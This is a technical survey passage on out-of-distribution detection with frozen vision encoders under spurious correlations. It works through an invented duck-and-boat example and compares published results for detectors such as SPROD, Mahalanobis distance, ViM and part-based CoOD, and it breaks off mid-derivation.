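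These results concern classification, so the models never had to reject an object. The background may have more influence in an OOD image because the object doesn't match any class name well, much as a tiny duck gives little evidence for "duck". But a large, easily visible boat could move the image vector away from every kind of bird. A wrong label can also have a low score. Running CCI on pictures of boats would show whether their similarity to "waterbird" comes from the water.

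COVAR also tests only the associations that its designers chose to vary. The search method in *SPELUNKA* doesn't need a fixed classification task, so it could find other associations, but a further test would be needed to show whether these raise the scores of OOD images.

### Captions or images alone

Image-only self-supervised models learn without captions or labels. MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. DINO learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image, and DINOv2 combines a similar objective with predicting hidden patches.

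*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these three with OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and SigLIP. All six image encoders were ViT-B transformers. The known classes came from ImageNet-1K and the OOD images from the usual four collections, with no controlled spurious correlation.

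DINOv2 had by far the lowest average FPR95, at 29.27%, compared with 54.23% for SigLIP. The paper scored the image-only models, including DINOv2, only by distance to the nearest ImageNet training images. It reported the best of four scores for each caption-trained model, which gave those models an advantage.

On two harder test sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO, SigLIP's FPR95 rose to 77.17%, while the paper gives 8.9% for DINOv2. The DINOv2 figure may be a misprint, because it would be odd for the model to make fewer mistakes on the harder images than on the easier ones.

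Zhao and colleagues suggest that CLIP loses visual detail because a caption describes the image only as a whole, while DINOv2 keeps that detail because it has to predict hidden patches. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. DINO and MAE also learn without captions, and both did much worse than DINOv2. The models also differed in their data and training schedules.

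The four scores also didn't include the strongest ways of using CLIP. NegLabel, which uses a list of unrelated words, has a published FPR95 of 25.40% on the same four collections with CLIP-B/16. That is slightly better than DINOv2 with nearest neighbours, although the two figures come from different papers. DINOv2 can't use such a list because it has no text encoder. CLIP's image vectors may be worse for measuring distances between images but still good enough for detection with the right words.

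#### What a classifier leaves out

A conventional image classifier is also limited because its training rewards only features that tell the known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Cats and dogs overlapped heavily in its features because the network had not been trained to distinguish them. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

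They then measured how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. For four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two vision transformers), they trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using labelled examples of both. Even with this information, which no real detector has, the linear classifier could not fully separate the harder OOD sets. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible. That holds for linear separation, but a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features.

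Features can also contain the information needed to detect OOD images, but with too much irrelevant information alongside it. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions most useful for a particular OOD set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that helped detect one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which OOD images to expect.

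An encoder trained only on two kinds of bird may have no feature that distinguishes the boat's hull from a bird's body. An encoder trained on a wide range of images probably has one, but it also has many features for water, reeds and sky, which can mask the hull's contribution to a simple distance score. Broader pre-training therefore makes it possible to detect the boat, but doesn't guarantee that any particular score will.

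### Why the best score depends on the encoder

De la Jara and colleagues found that the best detector can change with the encoder. They ran the same detectors on CLIP and two other vision-language models, all with B/16 image encoders, across 13 ordinary OOD tasks. Among five detectors that use no outside word list, the best one changed with the model in seven tasks. It still changed in five tasks when they compared only whole-image scores and added further controls.

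Most of these changes were clear. In 33 of the 39 combinations of task and model, the winner had an estimated probability above 95% of being the best.

The explanation lies in the level and the sharpness of an image's match to the class names, meaning its highest similarity and the lead of that similarity over the average. The table below adds a second encoder to the earlier invented example of the duck and the boat. Each cell gives the similarity to "waterbird" and then to "landbird":

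| Image | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.10 |
| Boat on a lake | 0.20, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.24 |

With encoder A, as before, the duck and the boat differ only in level, so the largest cosine separates them and MCM doesn't. Encoder B reverses this result because the two differ in sharpness but not in level. Someone who tested both scores on only one encoder would draw the wrong conclusion about which score works on the other encoder.

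The energy score behaves much like the level. When the similarities s_i to the K class names differ only slightly, De la Jara and colleagues show that

$$\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i} \approx \log K + \bar{s} + \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{2}$$

where s̄ is the average similarity. With encoder A, the duck's average is 0.25 and the boat's is 0.17. The variance term is 0.00045 for both, so the difference in energy comes entirely from the average.

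The training loss may affect how informative the absolute level of image-text similarity is. Half of CLIP's loss compares an image with all the texts in a batch, and adding the same amount to all of that image's similarities leaves this half unchanged. The other half compares each text with all the images, which limits such shifts. SigLIP's sigmoid loss is computed separately for each image-text pair, so it depends directly on the absolute level. The level might therefore be more reliable in SigLIP, but the ranking changes don't test this because the models differ in more than their loss.

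#### Class names and outside words

The best detector can depend on the known classes, even when the encoder stays the same. De la Jara and colleagues found that an ID ImageNet image usually matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest, which favours MCM. Satellite images and simple line drawings don't clearly match any of their class names, even when they are ID, and MCM performed close to chance on them.

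When De la Jara and colleagues tested subsets of the ImageNet classes, the largest cosine did progressively worse relative to MCM as the number of class names grew. A likely reason is that a longer list gives an OOD image more chances to match some name fairly well. The bird task has only two names, so rankings from ImageNet are a poor guide to it.

The benefit of NegLabel's outside words varied with both the known classes and the model. A word like "canoe" helps only if the encoder places pictures of canoes near it.

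Even the detector with the best worst-case performance had an FPR95 of 89% on one collection of known classes. The usual tests also have problems. De la Jara and colleagues found a photograph that appears in Places as an OOD image and in ImageNet as an ID image, so no detector can classify both copies correctly.

### Scaling up frozen encoders

The choice of detector may matter less as encoders improve. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two detectors on frozen vision and language models, in 59 combinations of model and task. The vision experiments used successive generations of DINO and three sizes of DINOv3. These models learn from images alone, and the tests did not control a spurious correlation.

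Neither detector needs class labels. The first is a Mahalanobis distance to the average of all ID vectors instead of the nearest class average:

$$d^2(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average vector and Σ describes how the vectors vary together.

The second detector, ReSCOPED, measures the local shape of the distribution. It trains a small diffusion network on the frozen vectors, uses the network to estimate the steepness and curvature of the log-density around an image, and divides the squared steepness by the curvature. For typical points in a high-dimensional standard Gaussian, this ratio is close to 1. Real image vectors may give other values, so ReSCOPED learns the usual range from ID images and flags images outside it.

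With weaker encoders, which detector was better depended on the data set. Both detectors improved with stronger encoders, and the gap between them almost disappeared. Using DINOv3-L, ReSCOPED had an AUROC of 94.3% with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, close to earlier results from fine-tuned models. Barkley and colleagues note that the ID vectors became more spread out in better encoders, but the OOD vectors moved even further away.

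Comparing the three sizes of DINOv3 gives better evidence for an effect of model size than comparing generations of DINO, which also differ in data and training. The study provides less evidence about caption-trained models. De la Jara and colleagues' results show that the choice of detector still matters a great deal for these models.

A spurious correlation can defeat the first detector even though it ignores class labels. Suppose an encoder makes two measurements. One describes the object and is +1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for a boat. The other describes the background and is +1 for water and −1 for land. With equally many birds of both kinds, each measurement has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 2r − 1. The squared distances are then:

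| Image | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Duck in a wood | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Boat on a lake | 1.0 | 2.8 |

At r = 0.9, the duck in the woods looks far more anomalous than the boat because it combines two measurements that rarely occur together. Even at r = 0.5, the boat looks the most typical of the three images because neither measurement distinguishes it from a bird.

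A better encoder could solve this by adding a measurement for hulls. If this measurement is 1 for the boat and varies around 0 with a variance of 0.01 among birds, it adds 100 to the boat's squared distance and nothing to that of an ordinary duck. At r = 0.9, the boat's squared distance is then about 103, far above that of the duck in the wood. Scaling could therefore help detect spurious OOD images if larger encoders add such measurements. However, the duck in the wood would still be the most anomalous bird, and a strict threshold would reject it along with the boat.

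### Ten encoders on the same spurious-OOD tests

The backbone tables in Zohrabi and colleagues' supplement are more direct evidence because they compare ten frozen encoders on the same five spurious-OOD tests, changing only the encoder. All ten are image-only. DINOv2-S is self-supervised, and the others were trained with various supervised recipes.

These are average AUROCs over the five tests. SPROD is the paper's own prototype method.

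| Encoder | Type | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 61.1% | 65.6% | 77.7% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Convolutional | 61.9% | 70.5% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 61.9% | 72.2% | 80.3% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 63.3% | 74.2% | 79.9% | 85.9% |
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 65.0% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 87.1% |
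| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 72.0% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 65.4% | 82.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2-S | Transformer | 70.2% | 83.1% | 79.7% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 69.7% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 70.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% | 90.1% |

Whether an encoder is a convolutional network or a transformer explains little of the difference in detection performance. The two best encoders with SPROD are Swin-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network. DeiT-B is also a base-size transformer, but it did worse than ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, SPROD's FPR95 was 42.3% with DeiT-B and 2.8% with Swin-B.

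#### Size and recipe

The four ResNets belong to one family, so they show the effect of size most clearly. On Waterbirds, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose steadily from 74.4% with ResNet-18 to 96.1% with ResNet-101. SPROD's rose only from 98.3% to 99.0%, so a better scoring method made up for most of the smaller network's weakness. Size mattered more for SPROD on Animals MetaCoCo, where the OOD images show new animals and its AUROC rose from 75.5% to 83.1%. On CelebA, SPROD stayed between 61% and 64%.

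ResNet-50 and BiT-R50x1 have nearly the same architecture but different pre-training recipes. Switching from ResNet-50 to BiT-R50x1 raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 12 points, more than switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 did. On Spurious ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 58.4% with ResNet-50 to 83.3% with BiT-R50x1.

But with the new recipe, the SHE score, which compares an image with a stored pattern for each class, fell from 83.0% to 63.6% on the same test. The recipe seems to have changed how the features are arranged in a way that suited the other score but not SHE.

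Comparing DINOv2-S with ViT-S comes closest to isolating the effect of self-supervision because both are small transformers, but their training data also differ. With SPROD, DINOv2-S was 2.1 points better on average. Most of that difference came from Animals MetaCoCo, where DINOv2-S had an AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 85.0% for ViT-S. ViT-S was slightly better on UrbanCars and Spurious ImageNet.

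With nearest neighbours, the average order was reversed:

| Test | DINOv2-S, nearest neighbours | ViT-S, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.2% |
| UrbanCars | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 91.2% | 83.3% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 80.5% | 79.6% |

DINOv2-S did much better with animals but much worse with faces and cars, so its large lead on ordinary tests doesn't carry over to every test with a spurious correlation. Model size may contribute, since Zhao and colleagues used the larger ViT-B version.

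#### Do the scores converge here too?

Feature-based detectors perform more alike with some encoders than with others. Four of the scores measure how well an input matches stored features or prototypes (Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, SHE and SPROD). Their average AUROCs span 17.4 points with ResNet-18 but only 5.2 points with ConvNeXt-B. This fits Barkley and colleagues' finding that the choice between feature-based detectors matters less with good encoders. But the range is still 13.3 points with DeiT-B, so a larger or newer encoder doesn't guarantee similar performance.

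Scores based on a classifier's outputs don't catch up. With ConvNeXt-B, maximum softmax probability is still nearly 18 points behind SPROD on average.

The rankings of detection scores also change between spurious-OOD tests, even with the same encoder. Relative Mahalanobis distance adjusts Mahalanobis distance for how unusual an image is among all ID images. With ResNet-101, it had the highest AUROC of the twelve scores on Animals MetaCoCo (83.8%), but its AUROC on UrbanCars was only 43.2%, worse than guessing.

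#### CLIP compared with the ten encoders

Zohrabi and colleagues also ran SPROD on the image vectors of CLIP-B/16, but only for Waterbirds. These results keep the score and the task the same:

| Encoder | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 99.1% | 2.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 99.0% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| ViT-S | 97.0% | 9.1% |
| DeiT-B | 94.1% | 42.3% |

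CLIP did no better than a good image-only encoder. An encoder therefore does not need to learn from captions to reject empty lakes and fields, and CLIP's strong results on this task are not evidence that its pre-training recipe resists spurious correlations better than others. The encoders might rank differently on the other four tests.

#### When a better encoder makes things worse

On CelebA, maximum softmax probability performed worst with the encoders that had the best averages. Its AUROC was 46.0% with ResNet-50, 30.9% with Swin-B and 30.4% with ConvNeXt-B. A classifier built on Swin-B or ConvNeXt-B features was usually more confident about a bald man than about a person with hair.

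One explanation is that the better encoders represent gender more clearly. At r = 0.9, gender predicts hair colour for nine out of ten training faces, so a classifier can use a clear gender signal to become very confident that a bald man is "not blond", a label that is arguably correct.

The same change of encoder helped on Waterbirds, where detection performance with maximum softmax probability rose from 62.3% with ResNet-50 to 88.1% with ConvNeXt-B. Better representations can make both the core and spurious features easier to read, so whether detection improves depends on which of them the score uses.

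## Which image representations separate known from unknown objects

A detector that has labelled images of the known classes does not need class names. It can instead measure how far a new image's vector is from the vectors of known images. Three common measures are the distance to a class mean, the distance to the nearest training images, and the Mahalanobis distance.

### Three distances in one example

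Suppose a frozen encoder represents each image by only two numbers, the first for core features and the second for the background. Waterbirds on water lie at (0.5, 1) and waterbirds on land at (0.5, −1). Landbirds on land lie at (−0.5, −1) and landbirds on water at (−0.5, 1). A boat on a lake lies at (0, 1), because it has the background of most waterbirds but no core feature of either class.

At r = 0.9, the background measurement of waterbirds averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The class means are therefore (0.5, 0.8) for waterbirds and (−0.5, −0.8) for landbirds.

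| Image | Distance to waterbird mean | Distance to landbird mean |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.20 | 2.06 |
| Boat on a lake | 0.54 | 1.87 |
| Duck in a wood | 1.80 | 1.02 |

The boat is 0.54 from its nearest class mean and the duck in the woods is 1.02 from its nearest, so the boat looks more familiar. The duck is also closest to the landbird mean, so a classifier based on these means would mislabel it.

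Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this error if the training set has enough minority-group birds. The duck in the wood has the same position as the other waterbirds on land, so its distance is 0, while the boat is 0.5 from any bird. But many detectors use the k-th closest image instead of the closest, which makes them less sensitive to odd training images. If only 50 training images show waterbirds on land and k is 100, the hundredth closest image to the duck is a landbird at a distance of 1, so the boat again looks more familiar than the duck. Zohrabi and colleagues describe nearest neighbours as highly sensitive to settings such as k.

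With Mahalanobis distance, the result depends on how much the core measurement varies within a class. At r = 0.9, the background measurement has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the duck in the wood is 1.8/0.6 = 3 standard deviations from the waterbird mean. If the core measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 among waterbirds, the boat is about 5 standard deviations away and the detector can flag it. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the boat is only 2.5 away and looks more familiar than the duck. Mahalanobis distance therefore needs an encoder that gives birds of one class nearly the same core features. It also requires estimating the variation in every direction from limited data, which Zohrabi and colleagues suspect makes it prone to overfitting.

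### Why a distance can flag what a softmax accepts

If we add a third measurement, for hulls, which is 3 for the boat and 0 for every bird, the squared distances from the boat to the two class means become 9.29 and 12.49. A softmax over the negative squared distances depends only on their difference. That difference is 3.2 with or without the hull measurement, so "waterbird" gets a probability of 96% either way.

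For the duck in the wood, the squared distances to the two means differ by 2.2, so its top probability is 90%. The softmax wrongly ranks the boat above the duck. The distance to the nearest mean ranks them correctly, because the boat is now 3.05 away and the duck is still 1.02 away.

The hull doesn't help a linear classifier trained on the two kinds of bird tell them apart either. Zohrabi and colleagues explain the difference between softmax and distance in terms of probabilities. A softmax estimates p(y | x), the probability of each known class given that the image belongs to one of them. A distance behaves more like p(x | y), the probability that a class would produce such an image, which can be low for every class at once.

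The SPROD paper compared two versions of its method on frozen encoders, changing only the last step. One version scored an image by its distance to the nearest prototype, and the other applied a softmax to the negative distances. The softmax made detection much worse on the tests with two classes and did less harm on Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet, which have many more classes. It also did considerable harm on Waterbirds with CLIP-B/16 image vectors, so the effect is not limited to image classifiers. Because the vectors and prototypes stayed the same, this is stronger evidence against the softmax than a comparison of two unrelated detectors would be.

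As in Ming and colleagues' 2021 experiments, distance-based scores did best on non-spurious OOD images. With a frozen ResNet-50 and house numbers or unrelated scenes as OOD images, SPROD and nearest neighbours both averaged an AUROC of 100.0%. Maximum softmax probability averaged 80.8%, and fell to 52.6% with UrbanCars as the known classes. The boat is harder to detect because it stays at (0, 1) if the encoder does not measure hulls.

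### The three stages of SPROD

SPROD is designed to give each group its own prototype without group labels for the images. It first scales every image vector to length one, a step that is not in the worked example.

1. It averages the vectors of each class and labels every training image by the nearest class mean.
2. It splits each class according to those labels. The correctly labelled images form one prototype, and the mislabelled ones form a separate prototype for each wrong label they received.
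3. It reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its own class and averages again.

The score of a new image with vector z is the negative distance to the nearest of all the resulting prototypes p_g:

$$S(z) = -\min_{g} \lVert z - p_g \rVert$$

In the example, the first stage labels every waterbird on land as a landbird. The second stage therefore puts these birds in a separate group, and the two waterbird prototypes are exactly (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The landbirds split in the same way.

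The third stage matters when the vectors are less neatly grouped. For example, a waterbird on a marshy bank at (0.9, −0.5) is 1.36 from the waterbird mean and 1.43 from the landbird mean, so it gets the right label and the second stage averages it with the birds on water. The third stage moves it to the land group because it is about 0.64 from that group's prototype and 1.55 from the other.

| Image | Distance to nearest class mean | Distance to nearest group prototype |
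|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.20 | 0 |
| Duck in a wood | 1.02 | 0 |
| Boat on a lake | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The refinement moves the closest prototype slightly towards the boat, so the whole improvement comes from the ducks. If the test birds have the same 90:10 mix as the training birds, the AUROC against boats rises from 90% to 100%. FPR95 falls from 100% to 0%, because the threshold no longer has to be loose enough to admit a duck at 1.02.

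### How well SPROD works

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five spurious-OOD tests, using a frozen ResNet-50 image classifier. The fourth column below gives the best result among the ten scores other than SPROD and nearest neighbours.

| Test | SPROD, AUROC | Nearest neighbours, AUROC | Best other score, AUROC | SPROD, FPR95 | Nearest neighbours, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
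| Waterbirds | 98.8% | 98.6% | 90.2% (Mahalanobis) | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| CelebA | 61.6% | 54.5% | 57.8% (Mahalanobis) | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| UrbanCars | 97.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% (Mahalanobis) | 19.0% | 42.5% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 82.1% | 79.7% | 81.9% (relative Mahalanobis) | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 85.3% | 77.4% | 85.2% (GradNorm) | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | 85.0% | 80.3% | | 49.1% | 58.4% |

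SPROD had the highest AUROC on all five tests, but on three of them its lead over the best rival was 0.2 points or less. Its average is high because it did badly only on CelebA, as every method did, while each rival also did badly on at least one other test. GradNorm, for example, which uses the size of a gradient as its score, nearly matched SPROD on Spurious ImageNet but had an AUROC of 46.6% on UrbanCars. A user who doesn't know which kind of spurious feature to expect would gain the most from SPROD. On Spurious ImageNet, the SHE score accepted fewer OOD images than SPROD (52.6%).

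The paper's main table lists a standard deviation of 12 points for FPR95 on Animals MetaCoCo, while the supplement lists 1.2. The two tables differ by a factor of ten for every method on that test, so one of them probably has a misplaced decimal point. The smaller value fits the results with other encoders better. If it is correct, the test is much less noisy than the main table suggests.

Plain class means were a competitive baseline. In an ablation on Waterbirds with frozen ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 encoders, the first stage alone did well at r = 0.5. All three stages performed worse at r = 0.9, and the full method declined the least.

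Another experiment tested whether any set of extra prototypes would work as well. It used K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide each class into as many clusters as SPROD had prototypes. SPROD generally did better than K-means on the three tests with strong correlations, and the two methods were about equal on the others. Repeating the third stage until the prototypes stopped moving gave no improvement over running it once.

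The method also needs few images. Using frozen CLIP-B/16 vectors on Waterbirds, Zohrabi and colleagues varied the number of training images in each minority group while keeping r at 0.5 or 0.9. With very few images, detection was slightly better at r = 0.9, perhaps because the nine majority images for each minority image made the averages more stable. By about four images per minority group (16 training images in total at r = 0.5 and 80 at r = 0.9), detection was better at r = 0.5. Both settings soon came close to the result with all 4,795 training images. However, the OOD images were scenes without a bird, so the test does not show that 80 images are enough to reject other objects, such as boats.

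### When mislabelled images do not reveal the minority group

SPROD assumes that a class's misclassified training images are those that share a spurious feature with another class. However, a moderate spurious correlation can mislead a detector without causing any training images to be misclassified.

At r = 0.6, the class means in the example are (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.2). The duck in the wood is 1.20 from the waterbird mean and 1.28 from the landbird mean, so it gets the right label. The boat is only 0.94 from the waterbird mean, so it still wrongly looks more familiar than the duck. No bird is mislabelled, so SPROD keeps one prototype per class and does not correct this error.

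If waterbirds have a core measurement of c and landbirds −c, the minority group gets the wrong label only when

$$2r - 1 > c^2$$

With c = 0.5, this requires r above 0.625. A better encoder raises this threshold. With c = 1, the duck in the wood gets the right label even at r = 0.9, but it is 1.8 from the nearest class mean, while the boat is only 1.02 from its nearest. An encoder that classifies every bird correctly can therefore hide the groups that SPROD needs to find.

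Real vectors are more scattered than these points, so some minority-group birds will usually get the wrong label, and the third stage can then group the rest with them. K-means could find both groups from their positions alone, but the paper's K-means variant could not do so here because it took its number of clusters from SPROD and so would also use one cluster per class.

Images also get wrong labels for reasons unrelated to a spurious feature. A wolf can look like a dog on any background, and a face in CelebA can have the wrong hair label. Prototypes built from such images describe look-alikes or labelling errors instead of a minority group. In Spurious ImageNet, most cues are each tied to a single class, as bird feeders are to hummingbirds, so a hummingbird without a feeder has no particular class to be confused with. Zohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that this fits their assumption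 less well.

With two classes, SPROD can make at most two prototypes per class. UrbanCars has four groups per class because the background and the second object vary separately. SPROD still had its largest lead on UrbanCars, so partly separating the groups can be enough.

### Earlier layers of the network

SPROD uses the encoder's final vector for the whole image. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 instead looked for information about new objects in earlier layers, sparse features, small subspaces, object parts, or images with the background removed. They can show where this information is, but none measured OOD detection on a spurious-OOD test, so we can only infer whether it remains useful when the background is misleading.

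In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on each chosen intermediate layer of two ImageNet classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection, where each direction ideally represents one visual concept. Their method, SAID, uses cosine similarity to compare an image's sparse features with the average for its predicted class, then averages the result over the layers. They used a vision-language model only to give the features readable names.

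SAID's average AUROC over eight ordinary test sets with new classes was 92.4% on the ViT, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. On the ResNet-50, its average was 89.6%, compared with 89.3%, and its FPR95 was slightly worse.

SAID's gain on the ViT came mostly from images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. It beat the best rival by 3.9 points on handwritten digits and 3.2 points on small grey pictures of clothing. On NINCO and SSB-hard, whose unknown classes resemble the known ones, its gains were 0.1 and 0 points. On the ResNet-50, it trailed the best rival by 3.5 points on NINCO and 8.2 points on SSB-hard.

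The best single layer varied in the same way. Earlier layers were best at separating textures and corrupted images, and the last layer was best for NINCO. An image of a boat on a lake is closer to the NINCO case because it has the same kinds of edges and textures as an image of a duck on a lake, so there is little reason to expect earlier layers to help much.

They could even harm semantic OOD detection. Karmacharya and colleagues count noisy, blurred and artistic images of known classes as OOD, and SAID is also good at flagging those. A detector of semantic anomalies makes an error if it flags a duck, when ducks are a known class, because the image is foggy.

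The Gram-matrix score that Ming and colleagues tested in 2021 also uses several layers. Under a spurious correlation, it did well on Waterbirds and ColorMNIST but had a low AUROC on CelebA, so the benefit of using several layers may depend on the spurious feature.

### Sparse features and small subspaces

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to convert the final vector that an ImageNet ViT-B/16 produces for an image from 768 numbers into 7,680 sparse features, of which at most 128 are active at once. Each ImageNet class had its own set of strongly active features, with little overlap between classes.

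OOD images activated the features of the class that the classifier assigned to them, but more weakly and more evenly than real members did. The detector measures the second of these differences. It takes the features that are most active for the predicted class, turns their strengths into shares that add up to one, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image's shares P and the class's average shares Q:

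$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If a class has average shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an image with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.17. An image whose features are all half as strong as usual has the same shares as the class average, so its divergence is 0. The score therefore doesn't measure the weaker activation that the paper reports in OOD images.

On five ordinary test sets, the sparse-feature method had the lowest average FPR95 of the 13 methods compared, at 40.96%. Relative Mahalanobis distance came second at 43.40% but had a slightly higher AUROC (87.60% against 87.26%). The sparse features' small advantage in FPR95 also depended on the encoder. With Swin-T, both relative and ordinary Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95.

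#### Sixteen directions per class

In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026), who also worked on the previous paper, used the sparse features to choose directions. For each class, their method PLUS takes the 16 features most active on average and keeps only the 16-dimensional subspace they span. It then computes a Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class's mean within that subspace and adds it to an existing detector's score, always with the same weight.

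They tested 18 detectors on seven ImageNet classifiers, with no vision-language model. The AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO improved in all 126 combinations. These are four of the detectors on two of the encoders:

| Detector | ViT-B/16, alone | ViT-B/16, with PLUS | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.5% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| ViM | 77.0% | 79.9% | 72.0% | 77.4% |
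| Nearest neighbours | 73.9% | 78.6% | 68.6% | 75.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.0% | 81.5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |

In the controls, a random 16-dimensional subspace gave no improvement over a strong Mahalanobis baseline, and 16 randomly chosen sparse features gave almost none. The final vector therefore does contain some of the information about similar new classes, in a few directions specific to each class, but the usual distances dilute it with hundreds of other directions. With very different OOD images, the addition sometimes reduced performance slightly, for example lowering the AUROC of one normalised version of Mahalanobis distance on the ViT from 93.3% to 92.3%.

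Both methods choose a class's features by how active they are. If 90% of waterbirds are on water, a feature that responds to water will be among the most active for "waterbird", even though being on water doesn't make something a waterbird. PLUS would then also measure deviations in the water direction. In the worked example, the duck in the wood deviates by 3 standard deviations in that direction, and the boat by only a third of one. ImageNet's correlations are mostly weaker, so the published gains may not carry over to a task with a high r.

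#### What the usual directions leave out

ViM finds the subspace in which known images vary most and measures how much of a new image's vector lies outside it. The length of this remainder becomes an extra logit, as if "unknown" were one more class. In the example with three measurements, birds vary in core features and background but not in hulls, so the boat's remainder is 3. Without the hull measurement, the boat would have no remainder, and ViM could not use the remainder to flag it.

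In Zohrabi and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison, ViM had an average AUROC of 99.8% on non-spurious OOD images but only 69.3% on spurious ones. ViM's score uses the part of an image's features that lies outside the main subspace of the training features. A large value for this part is a very good sign that an image comes from another source, such as a photo of a house number. But the features of scenes and objects that resemble the training backgrounds stay mostly inside the subspace.

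### Patches and object parts

If an image shows a boat on a lake, a single vector for the whole image mixes information about the two. CLIP also produces a vector for each patch of the image, and the vectors for the patches that cover the boat could in principle show that it isn't a bird. But attention passes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of the hull can also contain information about the water around it.

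Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that patches are too small and noisy and whole images too coarse, and that parts such as a wing or a handle are the right unit. Their method, CoOD, works on CLIP without further training. It builds its score in these steps:

1. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class.
2. An activation map, which marks the pixels that most support a given name, locates the object and then each part.
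3. CoOD blurs everything outside a part and encodes the part separately.
4. It multiplies the class probability from the whole image by the average probability of the parts.
5. It adds a second score for whether the parts are arranged as in known images.

The experiments also cover the alternatives. The table gives results for CLIP-B/16 on the usual ImageNet test and on CUB, a bird dataset, with half the species in each group of related birds known and the rest unknown. Neither test controls a spurious correlation. CoOD-F is a faster version that skips the blurring and compares part names with the vector of the whole image.

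| Score | What it compares | ImageNet-1k, AUROC | ImageNet-1k, FPR95 | CUB, AUROC | CUB, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Whole image with class names | 90.2% | 37.6% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| GL | Whole image and patches with class names | 91.0% | 35.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| ViM | Remainder outside the usual subspace | 61.9% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 83.8% |
| CoOD-F | Whole image with names of classes and parts | 95.4% | 17.9% | 92.1% | 31.7% |
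| CoOD | Whole image and separate parts with names | 96.2% | 18.6% | 95.2% | 22.7% |

Adding patches slightly improved detection on ImageNet but slightly worsened it for unknown bird species. ViM did poorly on both, possibly because CLIP's vectors vary in many ways unrelated to the known classes. If so, a large remainder is weak evidence that the object is new.

Parts helped far more, but CoOD-F achieved most of the gain without isolating anything in the image. On ImageNet, its FPR95 was even slightly lower than the full method's. The words for the parts therefore seem to matter more than encoding the parts separately, at least on these tests. The gain on CUB is surprisingly large. In a further experiment with CUB's own part annotations, a single part per bird raised the AUROC from 75.4% to 95.8%, and 12 parts gave 95.9%. An increase this large from one extra phrase should be checked independently.

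#### Why correlated parts help less

Liu and colleagues also explain mathematically why the background can spoil evidence from parts. Suppose a detector looks for n parts of a waterbird and finds each with probability ψ_in in a waterbird and ψ_out in an OOD image. The average counts differ by n(ψ_in − ψ_out). If the parts are independent, the standard deviation of the OOD count is

$$\sigma_{\text{out}} = \sqrt{n\,\psi_{\text{out}}(1-\psi_{\text{out}})}$$

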